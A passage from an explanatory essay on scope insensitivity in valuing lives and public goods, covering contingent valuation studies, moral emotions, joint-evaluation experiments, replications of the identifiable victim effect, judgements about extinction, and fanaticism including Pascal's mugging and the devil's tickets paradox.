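| Allowing for the pleasure of contributing | 689 | 1,485 | 2.2 |
| Treating all four spills as equally likely | 1,020 | 2,394 | 2.3 |
| Making no assumption about how answers are distributed | 1,141 | 1,327 | 1.2 |

### Budgets, contributions and doubts

If tight budgets kept people from paying more for the larger project, those with more money should respond more to its size, but in Norway they did not. A budget also doesn't limit what people would accept as compensation for a loss. Yet *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports that people ask for less than twice as much to give up two goods as to give up one.

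*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) also provides evidence against the explanation that even a rich household might keep only a small mental account for good causes. In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay for each death that a car safety device prevented per million drivers. Their answers were about the same whether the device prevented one death or ten, which implies that they would pay about ten times as much in total for the better device. People who had already reached the limit of such an account would not have answered that way.

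Others may treat the question as an appeal for a contribution. If $25 pays for a net over one pond, it does so whether ten ponds need covering or a thousand, so a donor has no reason to give more just because the problem is larger. This is a good defence of flat donations to real charities, and even a strict maximizer could accept it, since she cares about how much good the next dollar does.

It is less clear that this explains the survey answers. In *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994) found that a model of altruistic giving explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. The Norwegians were voting on a tax. Baron and Greene also told some people that the project's size was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them would pay their share of the cost, but this did not make them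 more sensitive to quantity.

People may also be buying moral satisfaction, which economists call a "warm glow". Allowing for this in Norway raised the ratio to 2.2, although the statistical tests became no clearer. Warm glow can't fully explain the neglect of quantity, because it also occurs when people only rate the importance of an issue and pay nothing.

There is better evidence that people doubt the larger project will deliver. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, cites a survey in which people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. The Norwegians also doubted the premise of their survey. They had read that the spill was certain, but on average they put the chance of a small one at 54 per cent and of a very large one at 27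 per cent. Correcting for this raised the ratio to 2.3. But a very large spill that is half as likely as a small one and does eighty times the damage still has forty times the expected damage, so these doubts justify only a small part of the flatness in what people would pay.

### When more adds little

Perhaps the extra coastline matters less. The Norwegian data fit a curve on which each doubling of the oiled coast adds roughly NOK 120 to what people would pay. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that many Norwegians think any serious spill would spoil Lofoten, which is a sensible view of a landscape, so the spill's exact size may not matter much to them.

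Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, prove a more general point. A consumer with consistent preferences can show as little sensitivity to scope as you like, provided her utility is "directionally bounded". Roughly, this means that utility approaches a ceiling as the environmental good grows while her other consumption stays fixed. For example, suppose a household's utility from saving N birds is

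U = dollars spent on other things + 90 × N / (N + 250).

The most the household would pay to save N birds is then the second term, which is $80 for 2,000 birds, $89 for 20,000 and $90 for 200,000. The household always prefers to save more birds, and nobody could exploit it with a money pump, yet the amount it would pay barely rises. Amiran and Hagen conclude that failing a test of scope sensitivity is not enough to reject a survey. They add that low sensitivity is not always acceptable, and that it matters how well ordinary goods can substitute for the environmental one.

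This model predicts that if someone else had already saved the first 2,000 birds, the household would pay only about $10 to save the other 198,000. Baron describes a test of a similar prediction by Diamond, Hausman and Leonard. People offered little more to protect three wilderness areas from logging than to protect one, as the model would predict. But others, told to assume that one or two areas were already safe, offered as much for the next area as the first group offered for one. If they had been near a ceiling, they would have offered much less. Carson objects that such tests rely on strong assumptions about preferences, but those assumptions can't easily explain a gap this large.

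The model also predicts flat payments only if N restarts from zero with each programme, which was the mistake of the donor who scored each rescue separately. If N counted every bird on the flyway, the existing population would be so large that the curve would be nearly straight, as it is for human lives, and saving 200,000 birds would be worth about a hundred times as much as saving 2,000. It doesn't help to adopt the view, set out by Lovett and Riedener, that an extra happy life matters less the more happy lives there already are, because in a population of millions, 200,000 lives are still a hundred times as large a share as 2,000.

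### Prices or attitudes?

Kahneman and colleagues think people use dollar amounts here to express an attitude, much as they might use a scale from "not important" to "very important", and that it is a mistake to read the amounts as prices. If so, people should rank issues in much the same way on different scales, and the number of lives at stake should have little effect on their answers unless something draws attention to it.

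The first prediction holds up well. Visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public issues by how much they would pay, how strongly they would support action, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. Each person used only one scale, but the four rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Baron describes a 1979 study in which people rated the seriousness of different kinds of death as multiples of a sum of money. The sum was $10,000 for some and $1 million for others, but both groups gave similar multiples, so the implied dollar values differed about a hundredfold.

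Numbers do have some effect when people notice them, but people seem to treat the number as one more feature of the problem instead of multiplying by it. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, a larger fall in an animal's population added about the same amount to people's concern whichever species was at risk. If a dolphin matters twice as much to you as some less popular animal, the larger fall should add twice as much to your concern for dolphins as for the other animal.

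On this account, someone who offers $80 to save any number of birds is saying that she cares quite a lot. She need not be wrong about birds, and the mistake is to treat her answer as a price. Kahneman and colleagues consider insensitivity inevitable in surveys that vary only the quantity of a good.

Carson disagrees. He lists over 30 studies in which separate groups of people would pay significantly more for a larger good, and blames most of the failures on small samples, unclear descriptions and hurried interviews. But a later review, cited in Chung's *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (2025), found that 27 of 59 studies failed such tests when the good was something people value without using it. More information does not always help either. For *Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation Studies* (2012), Søgaard, Lindholt and Gyrd-Hansen surveyed 2,004 men whom a clinic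 had invited to heart screening. The average amount the men would pay responded to the size of the benefit, but more than half of them failed the test individually, and more detailed information was associated with less sensitivity.

Insensitivity is therefore common but not inevitable. However, a study can pass these tests with a very small response. Carson counts a repeat of the bird survey as a success, but once he drops its two highest offers, the average offer rises only from $54 to $88 for a hundredfold increase in birds. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) found only three studies that could be used to judge whether the response was large enough.

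Researchers also disagree about how much sensitivity to scope is enough. After the Exxon Valdez spill, a panel of experts advising the US government asked for "adequate" sensitivity, then explained that "plausible" would have been a better word and that this was a matter of judgement. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) recount this history in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* and favour measuring elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1 per cent change in scope. Some economists reject elasticities below 0.2, but Dugstad and colleagues consider that threshold arbitrary.

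The measured elasticity can also depend on the formula. Lopes and Kipperberg report 0.27 between the smallest and largest spills, using a formula that divides each change by the average of the two values. The logarithmic formula used in the earlier table gives only 0.12. Chung found much higher elasticities, nearly 0.6, among 246 people who watched a nine-minute presentation on the Amazon. Each person then valued protecting 20 per cent of it and protecting 50 per cent. Those who gave real money offered far less than those who answered hypothetically, but they also gave more for the larger area.

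These economists ask whether a consumer could consistently give such answers, and almost any elasticity between 0 and 1 meets that test. They are not asking how much better it is to save more lives. Because lives have equal value, the standard for that question would be an elasticity of 1.

### Should grief and compassion grow with the number of deaths?

*The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (Nautilus, 2015) describes a study in which people predicted that they would be sadder after reading about 10,000 deaths than about five, but those who read the articles were no sadder about the larger number. Whether sadness should increase with the number of deaths depends on what purpose it serves.

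Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it matches its object, whether or not it is useful or virtuous. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, distinguishes an emotion's shape from its size. Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape, and manic glee at finding a lollipop has the wrong size. An emotion can also be too small. If you hear that a hurricane is about to destroy your home town and feel only a twinge of fear, your fear doesn't fit the danger, and feeling nothing would be no more fitting.

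If sorrow has to match the size of a loss, 10,000 deaths call for far more sorrow than five, and more than anyone could feel. Fritz accepts a similar consequence for emotions in general: the world merits more emotion than anyone has, so we often lack emotions that would be fitting, and many of these gaps are blameless. On this view, feeling the same sorrow for many deaths as for few falls short of an ideal, but we can't reasonably criticize people for it.

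In *What Virtue Adds to Value*, Pettigrove (2024) rejects the demand that emotions be proportional to value. Grief illustrates his view. A widow grieves more for her husband than for 10,000 strangers, but she need not think his death was worse than theirs. Her grief reflects what he was to her. It will probably also fade within months, as *The rationality of emotions across time* (2025) points out, though the loss is as great as ever. If only one strength of grief could fit the loss, her grief would have to be wrong either in the first weeks or later. *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change* defends the more plausible view that both the stronger and the weaker grief can be fitting.

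Compassion for strangers is harder to defend in this way, because no relationship explains why it should be the same for five victims as for 10,000. A better defence is that compassion directs our attention and prompts us to help, as a smoke alarm does without being louder for a bigger fire. But such an alarm doesn't indicate the size of the fire. Anyone who defends flat compassion this way has to accept Yudkowsky's second premise, that such feelings don't indicate how much the lives are worth.

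In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy, by which he means feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight. It focuses on one person, often someone nearby or similar to us, and misses the many others. He would prefer people to act on compassion, which is concern for others that does not require sharing their pain, and to decide how to help by weighing costs and benefits.

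Other psychologists reply that empathy is more flexible. Daryl Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham argue that people partly choose its limits. In a 2011 experiment by Cameron and Keith Payne, people felt less for eight child refugees than for one when they expected to be asked for money, but not when they expected no request. Jamil Zaki argues in *The War for Kindness* (2019) that people can widen their empathy with practice. These are fair corrections, and they suggest that some numbness protects people from costly demands. But even the people who expected no request felt only as much for eight children as for one, so their empathy did not grow in proportion to the number of lives.

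Making feelings proportional to the number of lives would not always be good either. A father who cared about his daughter only as one child among two billion would be a worse father, and this would not make him better at allocating a health budget.

### From households to governments

Many of these defences don't apply to government decisions. A household may have reason to stop giving once it has used up its charity budget, but that limit doesn't affect how much good a national programme does. A contributor's fair share depends on how people divide the cost, so it doesn't show whether the whole project is worth funding. A minister does nothing wrong by feeling the same about two disasters of different sizes, but she would be wrong to fund them as if they were the same size.

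If people are right that a larger programme is less likely to work, officials should lower their estimate of its probability of success, which lowers its expected value. They should not also lower the value they assign to the lives it would save.

Diminishing value can justify scope insensitivity for some goods. A second swimming lake may add little for a town that already has one, and a coast may lose most of its appeal with the first few kilometres of oil. Even for these goods, the total value depends on how officials divide up the problem. At the Norwegian valuation, avoiding eighty 5 km spills assessed separately would be worth NOK 86,880 a year to each household, against NOK 1,869 for avoiding a single spill covering the same length of coast. The defence is much weaker for lives, since the 200,000th person has as much to lose as the first.

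Attitudes are useful to a government as evidence of which problems the public cares about, but much less useful for deciding how far to go in solving one. As Dugstad and colleagues observe, if a policy's benefits were the same at every scale, the best choice would be the cheapest. If the public valued saving 2,000 lives the same as saving 200,000, a health ministry that acted on those valuations would save the smaller number whenever that cost slightly less.

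## What do people judge once they see the numbers side by side?

Each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number, and some might have changed their answers if they had seen the others. If people reject their scope-insensitive answers once they compare the numbers, those answers are poor evidence of what they value, and correcting them does not override anyone's considered judgement. If people stand by their answers after comparing, calling the answers hasty is not enough to justify overriding them.

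This framing treats values as what people endorse after thinking. Baron and Leshner (2000) defend that view in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* and add that people may want governments to act on their reflective values even when they don't live up to those values themselves. To study reflective judgments, psychologists often use joint evaluation, in which each person judges the options side by side, rather than separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one.

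### Treating like cases alike

In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person would give both the same rating. People gave them different ratings 62 per cent of the time. Everyone then rated the cases again in one of three settings:

| Second round | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Average fall in inconsistency score |
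|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens, as before | 38% | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 52% | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after a prompt to check one's first ratings for consistency | 51% | 48% |

The score adds up the gaps between the two ratings across all five pairs. Putting both cases on one screen clearly helped, but the further gain from the prompt could be due to chance. Overall, people fully resolved 46 per cent of their inconsistencies and left 30 per cent unchanged, including some they had acknowledged.

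Some of these changes may be random, since careless answers sometimes match by chance. But careless answers would also create mismatches in pairs that matched the first time, and the score, which counts every pair, fell in all three groups. People seem to want to treat like cases alike, even when nobody points out a conflict.

In two British experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people noticed inconsistency more readily in others' moral judgements than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). People might therefore find more of their own mistakes, and change more of their answers, by arguing with a friend than by looking at a questionnaire again alone.

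The economists Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball found a similar tendency in choices about risk. They asked students to make hypothetical retirement investments and showed them where their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory. The students' revised choices were, on average, more consistent with most of the axioms. However, someone can satisfy all those axioms without valuing lives in proportion to their number.

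Consistency requires giving equivalent cases the same rating, but it doesn't determine how much more to offer for a programme that saves 200,000 birds than for one that saves 2,000.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand lives

An experiment with 600 Americans addressed that question more directly by having each person judge three sizes of regulation in turn. Some people stated the national cost they would accept for regulations that would prolong 10, 100 and 1,000 lives. Others stated how many lives a regulation would have to prolong to justify costs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Presenting the numbers in ascending rather than descending order made no difference.

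People's answers generally rose with the numbers, but by less than ten times for each tenfold step. Some subgroups answered in strict proportion, and others went beyond it. An invented example, in which answers rise fivefold at each step, shows what the general pattern implies:

| Starting from | Smaller regulation | Larger regulation | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Accept $100 million for 10 lives | Accept $500 million for 100 lives | Falls from $10 million to $5 million |
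| Costs | Require 10 lives for $100 million | Require 50 lives for $1 billion | Rises from $10 million to $20 million |

In the actual answers, the value per life fell as the number of lives grew when people started from lives, but rose as the cost grew when they started from costs.

These results are hard to explain by saying that each additional life matters less. If it did, people who started from costs should have required more than ten times as many lives to justify ten times the expense, but they generally required less than ten times as many. It seems more likely that people raise whichever number they have to supply by less than proportionality requires. If so, their answers don't reflect a considered view about the value of lives, which supports Yudkowsky's premise that such responses are a poor guide to that value.

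Comparing numbers does not always lead people to choose the larger rescue. Most of Dickert and colleagues' participants preferred feeding 102 of 115 people to feeding 105 of 247, even though they saw both projects. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) compared separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choices in ten studies with 9,187 people. When they had to choose, more people supported a project to help a few children, such as four, than one to help a larger number of adults, such as six. People can therefore see both numbers and decide that something else matters more. This need not be a mistake, since children usually have more years of life ahead of them.

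### Asking about one person first

"Unit asking" prompts a comparison less obviously, by asking donors what they would give to help one person before they decide what to give to a group. Hsee and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Unit Asking* and found that it greatly increased donations in both real and hypothetical fund-raisers. They suggest that donors ignore the size of the group at first, but then try to be consistent with the amount they just named for one person.

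If that is right, donors who have named an amount for one child should give more to 200 children than to 20. Moche and colleagues found such a difference, as the first section described: the average gift roughly tripled when the group grew tenfold. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) did not find one in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*. In their four donation studies, with 2,045 people, the method raised donations, but people gave no more to larger groups than to smaller ones. The researchers also tried asking about steadily larger groups until they reached the full number. This raised donations further in three of the four studies, but donations still did not depend on the size of the group.

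A larger donation doesn't by itself show that the donor took the number of recipients into account. Someone who names $5 for one child may feel stingy giving only $10 to a whole class, and round up to $50 whether the class has 20 children or 40. In a fifth study, 537 people answered a contingent valuation survey instead of donating. Their answers varied with scope however the question was asked, so the effect can't be attributed to unit asking.

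The method also depends on people seeing the one person as part of the group. In three experiments, Americans imagined they worked for an aid organization and rated how strongly they wanted to support its projects, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, people gave the main project an average of 72, but 67 if they had already rated a separate, smaller project, perhaps because they felt they had done their part. In the third, people who first thought about one of the 20 children in the main project gave it 87, compared with 82 in the control group. These ratings show what motivates people to help, but not whether their support grows in proportion to the number helped.

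### When thinking makes people less generous

Yudkowsky hopes that people who notice their inconsistency will care more about large groups, but experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006) suggested that they might instead care less about a single victim. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger. Others read statistics about millions of people without enough food in several African countries.

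In the first experiment, with 121 people, half also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In another, with 165 people, half did some arithmetic before seeing the appeal, while the rest wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". The average donations were as follows:

| What people did first | Donation for Rokia | Donation after statistics |
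|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson and the arithmetic each cut donations for Rokia by about half, without significantly raising donations in response to the statistics. Showing people both her story and the statistics did the same. In a further experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story raised $2.38 alone but only $1.43 with the statistics.

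The lesson made people more consistent, but they gave less to the individual rather than more to the larger group, which Wei Dai called "dividing" instead of multiplying. Small and colleagues point out that nobody can say what the correct donation is, so the only demonstrable bias was the inconsistency, which people can remove by raising one donation or lowering the other. They also worry that charities would raise less money if donors lost their special sympathy for individuals.

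Some people may have given less to Rokia because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Small and colleagues tested this by telling some people that individuals attract stronger reactions than statistics, and others that statistics attract weaker reactions than individuals. The wording made no significant difference. But the test included only 99 people in four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. People who read either version also learned of a discrepancy they might feel obliged to remove.

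A more serious problem is that the original effect may not exist. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated and extended the work of Small and colleagues. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this attempt as a failure in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. The estimated effect of describing an identifiable victim was zero, and the margin of error ruled out an effect that explained more than about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's responses. If people don't feel extra sympathy for a named child, deliberation can't reduce it.

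Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, found a similar result with one sick child and eight, the comparison Yudkowsky called the worst case he had heard of. They recruited 2,003 Americans and analysed 1,835 responses. Participants imagined giving up to $5 towards a $500,000 treatment that would save either one child or all eight. They offered about $3 in either case, and names and photographs of the children did not make them favour the single child. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 41 earlier results that found only a weak advantage for identified victims, and a later reanalysis that corrected for unpublished failures and found practically none.

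These replications undermine the claim that people care less about eight children than about one, and with it most of the evidence that reflection makes us callous. They do not undermine scope insensitivity itself, because people still offered no more for eight children than for one. However, the test was not entirely fair, because donations were limited to $5, so someone who would give $3 for one child could not give eight times as much for eight, and the treatment cost the same for one child as for eight.

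### What reminders do to judgements about extinction

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second step, from near-extinction to extinction, was much worse than the first, because it would also destroy humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with about 2,500 people, using catastrophes that kill 80 and 100 per cent. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, these shares thought the second step was worse:

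| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder alone doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit. But different people answered each version, so the table does not show individuals changing their minds.

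Most people's first answer here did not show scope insensitivity. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only those deaths should think the first step is worse. The reminder changed what people counted. They may also have inferred from it what the researchers wanted them to count, since it mentioned the long future that extinction would prevent without giving a reason to ignore it. In a blog post about the results, Schubert concluded that ordinary people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable.

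Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. That fits the idea that careful thought favours his view, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many other ways.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried harder to get people to multiply. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's top priority. Half had first answered the same question about a danger to everyone in a city of a million. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Someone who counted only deaths and set the city's threshold at 20 per cent would set the world's at 0.0025 per cent, because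 the world has about 8,000 times as many people.

The lower threshold did not change people's priorities. The two groups gave almost the same answers when asked to divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and problems such as healthcare and homelessness. So people moved towards multiplication on one question but did not apply it to the next.

In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave half of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, and 85 per cent of the trainees solved at least two out of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. The trainees' threshold was close to that of the untrained group (20 against 22 per cent), and the priority they gave to reducing the risk also hardly differed. However, they estimated a lower chance of extinction than the untrained group, with a median of 5 per cent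 instead of 12.

These results count against a simple demand effect, because people knew which method the researchers wanted and still did not change their priorities. But they do not show that people considered multiplication and rejected it. The trainees may not have known how to apply the method to such an unusual case, or may have doubted that more money would reduce the risk. Some may also think that people who are suffering now should come first. Still, the results are some evidence against the expectation that most people will accept the conclusions of "shut up and multiply" once they have learned to multiply.

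### Small harms and absolute refusals

People might also reject a calculation because they disagree with its rules. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, gave a representative sample of 389 British people a series of choices about rationing healthcare. In each, they could help either a group with very large health burdens or at least as many people with much smaller ones. The principles that health systems commonly use imply that enough very minor burdens can outweigh one very large burden.

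Forty-four per cent of the sample did not always favour the more severely ill, even when the groups were the same size. Among those who always did, most rejected the idea that enough very small burdens could outweigh any large one. These answers show some public support for limited aggregation, and they are better evidence of what people value than the bird survey because respondents had to choose between the two groups. But respondents may not have heard the arguments against limited aggregation, such as the one about saving fewer lives, arms and fingers over three days.

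When researchers challenge an absolute refusal, some people withdraw it. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and asked whether any benefit could be great enough to justify them. On average, the students ruled out more than half of the acts whatever the benefit. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would make each act acceptable. The students could imagine such benefits for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

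In further experiments, people were less likely to express absolute values when the harm was small or improbable. Baron and Leshner conclude that such values are less fixed than they sound. That is fair but incomplete, because a student who thinks of a counterexample and still refuses may be stubborn, or may be expressing a rule about what one should do rather than a claim about how good the outcome is.

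### Does comparison reveal values or create them?

A person who revises an answer after seeing two numbers may have discovered what she thought all along, or she may have worked out a new answer on the spot because the question made the number stand out. People who are asked about 2,000 birds and then about 200,000, with nothing else changed, are likely to infer that the number should matter.

Nate Soares, whose essay *On caring* urged readers to multiply their concern, warns against forcing judgments to agree in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*. In his example, Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. Someone then asks her about a rich banker who steals $10 million. Her first thought is ten years, but she feels she has to be consistent with her earlier answer and says life. Soares calls this "false consistency" if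 she changes her answer only to make the two fit, without asking why they conflicted. She might have decided instead that five years was too harsh for the first thief.

Separate evaluation distorts judgement too, because a shopper who sees only "2,000 birds" cannot tell whether that is a lot. A side-by-side comparison gives people information they lacked, but a good test should also let them reconsider both answers and explain any change. It should vary other features as well as the number, so that people do not have to guess which feature the researcher cares about.

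Which kind of judgement deserves more weight also depends on the decision. An official who must fund one of two rescue programmes has to compare them, and would be foolish to rate each in isolation.

If both programmes cost the same, that official only needs to judge that saving more lives is better, other things equal. If the larger one costs three times as much, she also needs to know how much better it is. The Americans who judged 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in turn could not have told her, because the value they placed on each life rose or fell with scale depending on whether they started from costs or from lives. To justify a constant value per life, she would need an argument such as the one from separability, because most people do not arrive at a constant value just by seeing the numbers together.

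## What happens when tiny probabilities meet enormous stakes?

If every life adds the same value, and a chance of saving lives is worth its probability times that value, then a large enough prize can justify any gamble. Suppose a rescuer can either save a million people for certain or take a 1-in-10^20 chance of saving some larger number. The gamble has the higher expected value once that number exceeds 10^26. In general, when a sure option is worth v and a gamble pays V with probability p,

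p × V > v whenever V > v / p.

If value has no upper limit, a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny chance of winning it. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good, a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater good is better. Likewise, it is better to accept any sure harm than to run a tiny risk of some sufficiently greater one.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. The donor can buy mosquito nets, which will certainly prevent one death, or fund research into an exotic form of computing, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10^100 and the nets would save a billion people.

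Philosophers have also made such arguments in earnest. In 2003, Nick Bostrom argued that so many people could live in our supercluster of galaxies that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10^24 would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Russell (2021) points out in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that anyone who chose the risk reduction over saving the 100,000 people would almost certainly have sacrificed them for nothing.

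### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the best-known version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on the existence of God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, far more than the 3^^^3 of the dust-speck case. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that the threat is real were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3 expected deaths.

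Yudkowsky explains that a standard way of setting probabilities does not ensure that a threat's probability shrinks as fast as its size grows. This method makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, but the enormous number 3^^^^3 can be described in a few symbols. He considered an extra penalty for hypotheses that require vast amounts of computation, but called it a hack. The penalty would also favour the idea that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

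A commenter asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, and suggested that the chances of it raising or lowering the risk cancel out. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in his post, arguing that unless they cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them decides the matter. Another commenter worried that someone who pays could be exploited by anyone able to name a big number. That is a sensible reason not to pay muggers, but someone who decides by expected value has to weigh it against 3^^^^3 lives.

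Yudkowsky himself writes that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the five dollars, though he admits that he has no satisfactory solution. He worried mainly about an AI that followed the calculation and had no instinct to refuse.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with Pascal as the victim and more manageable numbers. Pascal values every extra day of happy life equally, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is

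10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Pascal may have conceded too much. At first he gave the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres, and thought 20,000 livres much less likely. Once the mugger claimed to have magical powers, Pascal gave every promise the same probability, however large. If he had kept lowering the probability as fast as the offers rose, no offer would have been worth taking. But it is hard to justify lowering it without limit, because someone who could grant any number of days could grant 10^18 as easily as 10^12.

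Pascal could also allow for errors in his estimates. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, imagines that half of all muggers have a 1-in-10^16 chance of being honest and half a 1-in-10^20 chance, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers a prize that would give him a 50 per cent expected return if the estimate were correct:

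| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | Expected value using the average chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 days |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7,500 days |

He should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest to him and pay the others. In a more realistic model of his errors, he should sometimes refuse even an offer that seems worth a hundred times his wallet, but he would still accept a large enough offer.

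### The devil's tickets

Rejecting expected value theory does not solve the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades. Each new ticket gives ten times as many years as the last, but its chance of working is 0.999 times as high.

| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
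|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. She can respond in only three ways. She can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which amounts to fanaticism. She can refuse a trade somewhere, no matter how many years it offers, which they call timidity. Or she can deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the final ticket isn't better than the first.

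Beckstead and Thomas say little about denying transitivity, but they think it is fair to treat the paradox as evidence against transitivity. The familiar objection is that the devil can use someone with intransitive preferences as a money pump by charging her a fee to swap the last ticket for the first.

Timidity, the view that some small drops in probability cannot be made up for by saving any number of extra lives, means refusing what look like clear improvements. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new design would save 10,000 instead, except that one win in a hundred would save only 999. A further change multiplies the usual number by ten again and saves one fewer person in that one case. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could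 make up for the drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent has to reject at least one of the changes.

Fanaticism has a less obvious problem, which the St Petersburg gamble illustrates. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if heads comes up on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. By expected value, the gamble is therefore better than any prize you could win from it, so you would always rather give back your prize and play again.

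Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism produces gambles like this even without expected value theory. For any prize, a fanatic can find a second so large that a 50% chance of it is better, then a third so large that a 25% chance of it is better than the second, and so on. A fanatic has to reject one of two very plausible principles. The first is that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. The second is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

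Infinite prizes make matters worse, because a fanatic prefers any chance of one to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain, and correct, that an infinitely good outcome is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for one instead of building a utopia.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are more absurd. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when we multiply all the values at stake by the same number. Anyone who denies fanaticism must either reject this principle or hold that a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value. The argument is less persuasive against people who think we should be more cautious when more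 is at stake, since they reject the principle deliberately.

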